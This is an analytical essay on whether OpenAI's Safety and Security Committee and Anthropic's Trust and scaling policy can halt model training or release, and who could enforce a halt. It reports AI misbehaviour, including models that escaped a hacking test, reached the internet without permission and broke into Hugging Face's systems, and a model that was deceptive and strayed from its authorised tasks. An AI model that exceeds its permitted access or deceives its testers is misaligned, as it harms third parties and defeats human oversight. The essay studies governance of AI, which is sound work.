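The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or amend its charter in ways that specifically harm the Foundation's special stock. The Foundation could therefore block an attempt to avoid a halt by selling the model to another company, if the model counted as a material asset. Unilever bypassed the directors of Ben & Jerry's in a similar way, by transferring the brand's business in Israel to another company. Anthropic's Trust would get only advance notice of a comparable deal.

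When the company's directors deal with a safety or security issue, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could give little weight to the harm to outsiders and launch the model. OpenAI's directors may not weigh the stockholders' gain against the danger at all, and this includes the gain of the Foundation, which is itself a stockholder.

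Directors can still cite money if they tie it to the mission, for example by arguing that revenue pays for safety research. A judge would struggle to tell whether such an argument was sincere. But the rule does bar directors from launching a dangerous model simply to make money, and directors who recorded that reason in their minutes would be admitting a breach of the charter.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power to make the company halt. Under the memorandum, it can order the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. For example, the committee can hold back a model that meets every threshold but often misleads its testers.

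### A halt order, step by step

If OpenAI planned to launch such a model in two weeks, the company would be the first to decide whether to release it. Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release.

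The committee then has to learn about the problem. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models, and has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Nearly all of this information comes from people whose work the committee judges. The company presumably also decides which releases are "major".

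The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has another source of information. The agreements let him observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and entitle him to all the safety information that the directors receive. This keeps the directors from withholding that information from him, but managers could still withhold it from both him and the directors. In 2022, for example, Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, even though she was a director.

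If the briefing worries the committee, the committee can ask for more information. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could probably use this right to have the company's testers run another experiment, or to bring in outside experts to examine the model. It can then require extra monitoring, limit the release to a smaller group of customers, or block it until the company fixes the fault.

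Early descriptions left it unclear whether the committee could stop a release on its own. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which included Altman. By February 2025 OpenAI described the authority to delay a release as the committee's own. In the Delaware News summary of the restructuring terms, the committee also holds this power.

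The agreements provide for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, so the committee can veto those actions as well as give orders. If Altman launched the model anyway, the Foundation could presumably sue the company for breach of contract and ask a judge to stop the launch. It could also go to the company's board, where five of the nine directors could order Altman to comply, or dismiss him. If the directors refused, the Foundation's board could replace them.

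The Foundation is the most likely to override the committee. A board can generally change the membership of its own committees, so a majority of the Foundation's directors could put more compliant people on this one. They could not openly abolish its power over releases without breaking the agreement with California, under which the committee "will continue to have" that power. They must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The contract between the Foundation and the company is easier to alter, because they are its only parties and most of the same people sit on both boards, though they would have to send any material amendment to the attorney general.

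### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

The agreements name only one degree of halt explicitly. For the others, the committee would have to rely on more general words:

| Degree of halt | Words that support the committee | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying one release | Power to halt "the release of models or AI systems" | None about the power itself |
| Restricting internal use | Oversight of "deployment"; power to require "mitigation measures" | Use by the company's own staff is not a release in the usual sense |
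| Stopping a training run | Oversight of "model development"; approval right over safety and security actions | Halting a release may be the furthest the committee can go |
| Stopping frontier development | The same words as for a training run | The order would take over the company's whole strategy |

Whether the committee can pause training depends on how one reads "up to and including halting the release". If the phrase limits how much a measure may cost the company, the committee can order many smaller measures, which could include a two-week pause in training if that cost less than keeping a finished model off the market. If the phrase limits the kind of measure, the committee can do nothing stronger than block a release and cannot stop a training run.

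The broader reading has good support. It would be odd for a committee to oversee how the company develops models but be able to act only once a model is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also supports including internal use, because it treats "internal deployment" as one of the stages at which the company applies safeguards. The main argument against the broader reading is that the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI had publicly described was mostly the review of releases.

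OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. These two documents could probably settle how far the committee's power extends. California's attorney general was due to receive the contract promptly, so the state may know the answer even though the public does not. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the contract was still in force.

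If the committee has no power over training, it could still warn the company that it will never approve the release of a model trained under unsafe conditions. The company would then have less reason to finish the training run. But the warning would not deter the company if it wanted the model only for its own research.

It is also unclear what counts as a safety issue. The coalition Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also mentions a rumour that OpenAI trained a model called Astra with a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. An engineer could call this an efficiency decision, while a safety researcher might consider it the most important safety decision of the year. If managers decide which questions count as safety issues, they also decide which ones the committee hears about.

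The committee may be able to decide some of what counts as a safety and security issue. Under the memorandum, the safety and security issues covered by the mission-only duty include all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role. So if the committee objected to the training technique, the company's directors would arguably have to consider only the mission when they responded. Management could reply that the committee had exceeded its authority, and the outcome of that dispute would depend on the unpublished contract.

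OpenAI may soon create a natural point for the committee to intervene in training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If the committee had to approve that documentation, it could stop a run by withholding approval.

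### Two delays that met no resistance

The clearest evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

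This is better evidence than exists for Anthropic's Trust, whose known advice on Claude Mythos Preview agreed with what management seems to have wanted anyway. OpenAI's committee asked for delays and the company waited. But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, and he called them requests rather than orders. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short and cheap to argue about. A one-week delay to rerun a test costs very little compared with six months of lost sales.

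### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI had its most serious known safety failure. On 21 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of their hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

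Several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that a model was reaching the internet and exchanging messages in ways the company had not allowed. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the models' activity caused an internal service to fail. The leaders who handled the failure did not know what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests, and within days the models were inside Hugging Face's systems.

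It is not known whether anyone told the committee about these signs. Its only documented role was in the review afterwards. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published two accounts in August, one of the incident and one of the slowdown in training that followed, and neither mentions the committee.

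The model that did most of the damage in the incident was built for internal research, and OpenAI never planned to release it. A committee that could only block launches would have had no occasion to review that model, however well managers briefed the committee. To stop the tests, it would have needed both the broader reading of its authority and a report from the team that noticed the problem in May.

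The committee would also have needed to act fast, which is hard for part-time directors. OpenAI has since given the job to its staff. When its monitoring system raises the most severe kind of alert, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The committee could usefully review those rules and insist on approving the restart after a serious incident, when there is more time to think.

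### The slowdown of summer 2026

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research computing clusters for any task in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then allowed tasks to resume one by one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy.

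By 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. According to Not For Private Gain, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

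OpenAI therefore restricted internal use and paused training within a few weeks, although both halts were partial and temporary. The company writes only "we", so it is not known who made the decisions. The committee may have ordered the pause, approved it or only heard about it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra, but no role for the committee has been publicly documented.

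The pause shows that OpenAI can stop some of its training for two weeks and survive. It is weak evidence of the committee's power, because the company's leaders evidently agreed to pause. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop. Its models had just attacked another company, and its policy, according to Fortune, committed it to pausing development at the critical level.

On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated critical for hacking ability. The company had said beforehand that only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first. The committee can require this kind of restriction, but it is not known whether it did so here.

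### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

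The committee's power to go beyond the company's thresholds is meant for cases like this one, where the problem seems to have been how the model behaved rather than how dangerous its skills were. But Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) and CBS News both describe the decision as OpenAI's, and an employee explained it publicly. It is not known whether the committee ordered the halt. Jain's team may have persuaded Altman without help from the Foundation, or the company may have acted because it expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee would have affected the decision without leaving evidence that it had.

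The halt may not have cost OpenAI much money. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited weeks rather than months for an improved model.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

The committee is not known to have fought management over a launch worth billions of dollars. If it ever does, it will need support from the Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the company.

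In early September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreements require them to take annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations. This may help a director who is confused about those duties, but it will do less for one who sincerely believes that what is good for the company is good for humanity.

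Later that month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The agreements gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation, and his appointment appears to meet that deadline. The California version refers to a "current" director, which might have meant that an existing member should leave the company's board, but the Delaware version requires only two Foundation directors who are not on it.

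One more independent director could decide a close vote. Suppose the committee orders a halt, management refuses, and the company's nine directors vote on whether to enforce the order. If they side with management, the Foundation's board can vote to replace them. Assume that Kolter and Christiano back the halt, that everyone else votes the same way on both boards, and that a simple majority decides:

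| Company's board, for and against the halt | Foundation's board before Christiano | Foundation's board with Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–4 | 6–4 | 7–4 |
| 4–5 | 5–5 | 6–5 |
| 3–6 | 4–6 | 5–6 |

In the top row, the company's board enforces the halt itself. In the middle row, the Foundation's vote would have tied without Christiano, but with him the Foundation could replace the directors who wanted to launch. In 2024 OpenAI named three other committee members, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sit on the company's board. If all three are still on the committee and its members vote together, they need only one of the Foundation's other six directors to win a vote there.

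Finding that ally could be difficult. The coalition Not For Private Gain lists five of the six, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, each run a bank that is an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. The sixth, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, is not on the coalition's list. The committee is more independent than the board it would have to persuade, since its only member on the list is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large OpenAI customer.

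The Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI's growth. OpenAI gave it a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. At the restructuring, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only duty forbids the committee's members to weigh that gain, but they may find it hard to ignore because a richer Foundation could give more to medical research.

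### Part-time members and borrowed staff

Everyone on the committee has other work. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". On that view, the committee mainly checks the company's work and may not need many staff of its own.

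Five part-time directors cannot follow the work of thousands of employees closely enough to notice what a briefing leaves out. Before the Hugging Face incident, even the company's own leaders did not know what one of their teams had seen. A few full-time investigators reporting to Kolter could talk to such teams every week. The Foundation already has the right to demand staff from the company, so it could probably set up this group without changing the agreements. Investigators borrowed from the company might hesitate to criticise colleagues they would later rejoin, which is a reason to hire some from outside.

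Christiano's appointment helps the committee more with expertise than with time. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later tested frontier models for the US government. He and Kolter are better equipped to question a disputed test result in detail than any of Anthropic's current trustees. However, Christiano will be another part-time member, because he is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

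Outsiders may learn more from OpenAI's first annual report on its progress towards the mission. The agreements require a fully public report at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since the restructuring's first anniversary in late October. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in the report when the committee has delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

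## Written promises to stop, and who can change them

A committee or trust that wants a costly halt can argue for it more easily if the company has already promised in writing to stop at that point, although OpenAI's safety committee can hold back even a model that meets all of the company's own thresholds. OpenAI made such promises in its 2018 Charter, its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

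| Text | Operative words | Degree of halt | Who judges and decides | Who can amend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter | "stop competing with and start assisting this project" | OpenAI's own frontier development | Nobody named | No procedure |
| Preparedness Framework | "halt further development" | Training, at the "critical" level | Chief executive or a delegate, on staff advice; the board can reverse the decision | The same people, by the same process |
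| Frontier Governance Framework | "the model is not deployed" | Release, and internal use in some cases | OpenAI's leaders, by the process above | The company, with its legal department in charge; the safety committee sees material changes |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Potentially all four, under conditions that depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the Trust |

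### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter is a short statement of principles, separate from the corporate charter that the company files with Delaware. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

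Read literally, this is the largest halt that either company has promised, because OpenAI would give up its own frontier programme. But the other project would continue with OpenAI's help, so the clause would end a race without stopping development.

The clause is also easy to avoid. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If OpenAI's researchers agreed, Sam Altman could still reply that Anthropic was not value-aligned, or that its chance of building AGI within two years was only 40%. The Charter does not appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

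### OpenAI's broad framework and its narrow one

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more definite trigger. The April 2025 version sets two levels of dangerous ability in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

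The company can therefore end such a halt by writing the missing standard and deciding that the model meets it. The promise may well have contributed to OpenAI's partial training pause in August 2026, but OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high or critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

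The Frontier Governance Framework is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

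Suppose a model still in training learns to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The newer Frontier Governance Framework puts that ability in its top tier for hacking, and the Preparedness Framework defines "critical" very similarly. The Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the newer framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI adds that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies that one with unacceptable risk should not be, but it never promises to stop the training.

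The difference matters because California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, and OpenAI has named the narrower document as the one that meets the state's law.

Several OpenAI officials can propose changes to this framework, including the general counsel and the head of safety systems. The company must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. The framework does not require the committee's approval, though the committee might claim the right to approve changes under its wider powers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes only one later change to the framework's web page, detected on 10 September, which affected only formatting.

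### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of protections. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' abilities exceeded what those protections could handle. The promise covered both training and release. It applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI.

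The October 2024 version replaced some fixed requirements with more flexible ones. According to Anthropic's summary, the new version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it widened the exception, so that Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

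In May 2025 Anthropic changed its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company argued that the relevant weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. That may be right, but the episode shows that Anthropic can relax a standard shortly before having to meet it.

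The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's general promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic now distinguishes between the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

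Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company can use these reports to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match or exceed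 their protections, and delay until it does.

Suppose Anthropic's next model crosses the threshold and needs six months of safety work. If no rival is likely to catch up within two years, the first promise requires the delay. But if OpenAI unexpectedly builds an equally capable model after two months, the duty to delay may end with four months of work left. If OpenAI has also been careless about safety, the second promise doesn't apply either. Anthropic is therefore least bound to halt when its rivals are close behind and careless, which is also when a halt would hurt its business most.

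In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). In its current policy, it also says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover. A trustee could quote this wording to the board, but it does not require Anthropic to pause.

### What the Trust approves and what it only hears about

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees can object to a weaker promise but cannot veto it. Since April 2026 they have had more say over outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports:

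| Matter | The Trust's part |
| --- | --- |
| Changing the policy | Anthropic consults it; the board decides |
| An ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after the two officers have approved it |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from other companies' AI | Must approve it, as must the board |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Can demand one, public or private |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Must approve them |
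| Training, test results and safeguards | Regular briefings |
| Deciding that a model or the company has met a threshold | None specified |

The Trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports is the closest thing it has to a veto over going ahead. But the two officers could rewrite a report to rely less on what other companies were doing, and then approve it themselves. The board could also remove the right from the policy. If the other Trust directors objected, the founder-elected directors would need one Trust director's vote, or a tie that the chief executive could break.

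Demanding an outside review may help the trustees more. None of the four current trustees specializes in AI safety. The reviewers would see a nearly unredacted report and could publish their disagreements, but they have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can release a model during that time.

### Halting alone, or only with rivals

In a June 2026 blog post, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone" (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

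The next month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Dario Amodei and several other co-founders signed it. The letter did not commit any company to stopping.

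That September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

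He argued that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. But Lawfare explains that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement among rivals to limit their output, which American antitrust law treats as automatically illegal. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Stopping alone avoids the antitrust problem, so it may be the legally easiest way for the companies to halt, although it is the way they least want to.

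Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that AI offers great benefits and can be built safely. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, not on what rivals do, and Amodei could withdraw it without asking the board.

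Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and especially whether the head of the leading company should set the pace. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety is also a race to superintelligence, which draws other companies in. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland calls for AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

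A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic's position. If Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if they build advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake, because it raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. This assumes that a halt would only hand the lead to someone else. If it led a rival or a government to slow down as well, the 60% might be too low. The people estimating the 80% also have a large financial stake in the answer.

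### The threshold of 10 November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research was the first major test of its rewritten policy. The company would meet it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, with the trend likely to accelerate further.

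In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

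The company's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

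On 2 November Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it. Zinner points out that waiting for benchmark results could delay a safety decision until after the research it was meant to govern. But outsiders cannot check a decision based on Anthropic's unpublished forecasts.

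The policy did not automatically require a halt at this point. It called for:

- ambitious research on security;
- comprehensive records of critical AI development work, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended;
- internal testing that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than outside bounty hunters do;
- Risk Reports on all of this, subject to outside review.

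Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company finished a version of the internal testing goal limited to chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 policy, by contrast, required matching safeguards for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones.

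The two conditional promises probably did not require a delay either. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close. After the Hugging Face incident, there was also unlikely to be strong evidence that every rival had its risks under control.

In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company could extend the delay if it was not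 satisfied with its progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay to training. Amodei's essay supports the second account. Anthropic postponed the start of a training run, which is milder than stopping one already under way. It could also keep selling and using its existing models.

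Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and said no incident had prompted it. The threshold may have influenced the decision, since the delay served two aims the policy sets at that level, but no one has established a direct link. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators now working inside the company may be able to answer that.

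Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. According to Nolan, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The trial restricts internal use only slightly, and Anthropic is imposing it without waiting for its rivals.

It is not publicly known whether the board or the Trust took part in the threshold decision or the delay. The policy leaves such judgements to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. American securities law requires a majority of directors to sign a registration statement, although they often authorise an executive to sign amendments for them. The directors were therefore formally responsible for telling investors about the threshold, but this duty did not require them to vote on a halt. The trustees should have heard about the acceleration in their regular briefings.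 If they thought six weeks was too short, they could demand an outside review of the next Risk Report or argue their case to the directors.

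## Who outside the company could enforce a promise to halt

Suppose a company's policy prohibits releasing a new model, but management plans to launch it in ten days and the directors do nothing. To stop the launch, an outsider needs a right to sue, a duty or promise that the launch would break, and a judge willing to act within those ten days.

Lawyers call such an emergency order a preliminary injunction. American judges usually grant one only if the plaintiff will probably win the full case and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. They also weigh the harm the order would do to the other side. A judge could instead tell the directors to study the test results and vote again, and the launch might then go ahead a week late.

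### Stockholders with $2 million of shares

Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits who can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public's interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. According to Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), the limit applies to every type of claim, whether stockholders sue for themselves or on the company's behalf.

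The exception for listed companies lowers the stake that Anthropic's investors need to sue from about $30 billion, at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, to $2 million. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each, so $2 million buys about 24,100 of them, and 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its investors still need 2%, or about $10 billion at the restructuring's valuation. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, which would also lower its requirement to $2 million.

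Anthropic's Trust holds a single share, which is too little to meet the threshold for suing the directors for neglecting the mission. The trustees would need holders of $2 million of ordinary stock to join them. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is easily large enough for it to sue alone.

Plaintiffs who own enough stock can sue, but section 365 still normally protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence about what the directors read and whose interests they served, and most of that evidence is in the company's files. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect certain board records, but if the company refuses, they may have to sue for the records first.

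Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so campaigners cannot buy shares afterwards in order to sue. Stockholders must normally ask the board to bring the case itself, or explain why asking would be pointless. All this could easily take longer than ten days.

According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a freelance journalist's 2025 investigation, no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and legal scholars could not find a single such case. Part of the reason may be that few of these companies are publicly listed. The examples ABC News gives, which include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic. The people entitled to sue also have little reason to do so, because winning a halt in court would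 probably lower the value of their shares. Employees who hold stock and fear the model, or charities that have received shares from the founders, might be more willing to sue.

If the plaintiffs won, the judge would most likely send the decision back to the board. To forbid the launch, the judge would have to weigh the danger against the revenue, and the statute gives that job to the directors.

Investors could separately sue under federal securities law if a company had misled them about its safety practices. They would normally recover money for the fall in their shares' value, but the model would stay on sale.

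### Suing the trustees, and the trustees suing

The parties that can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement are the voting trustees, the company, the holder of the founders' Class F share and some large outside stockholders. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that stockholders qualify only if they have held a large enough stake in the company for long enough.

These people would be suing the trustees, who are the ones bound by the agreement. They might complain that the trustees had left a board seat empty for months or had ignored the public's interests. They would have to show that the trustees had broken the agreement, and judges generally defer to trustees on choices an agreement leaves to them. A court could order the trustees to fill the seat, and in a serious case might replace a trustee, but it could not use this agreement to order Anthropic to withhold a model.

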